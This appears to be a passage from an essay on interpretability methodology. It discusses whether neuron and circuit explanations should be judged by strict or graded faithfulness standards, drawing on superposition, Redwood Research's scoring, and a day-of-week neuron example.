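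A standard that allows no other effects, however small, may exclude nearly every neuron. In a model with superposition, inactive features still contribute small errors, so almost no neuron or circuit is completely irrelevant to an output. Bushnaq and colleagues think leaving out these small contributions is usually worth it, because the description becomes much shorter and remains accurate in almost all cases of interest. They suggest asking whether a decomposition is robust to the ablations people are likely to perform. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* also treats importance as a matter of degree.

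Redwood Research's method allows only replacements that would be perfectly equivalent if the hypothesis were true, yet the researchers accept hypotheses with imperfect scores, which they acknowledge is inconsistent. One of them later wrote that they did not really know what the scores meant. A score of 70% could come from a description that is correct but lacks a few details, or from one that is wrong in an important way.

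Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, eventually concluded that very faithful explanations were infeasible for models beyond toy examples. In comments on the Redwood Research post, he recommended judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks. This approach avoids having to interpret an abstract score, but success at one task does not show that a neuron's label will be accurate in another.

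A graded measure seems more useful for most purposes, provided it reports the worst domain as well as the average. For our neuron, words that indicate which day account for 99.9% of activations in broad text but only 8% in database code. The first number is enough for someone explaining how the model completes emails. The second is a strong reason not to delete the neuron from a model that writes database code. "One function across all contexts" can still mean that there are no exceptions, while the graded measure shows how far a neuron falls short of that standard.
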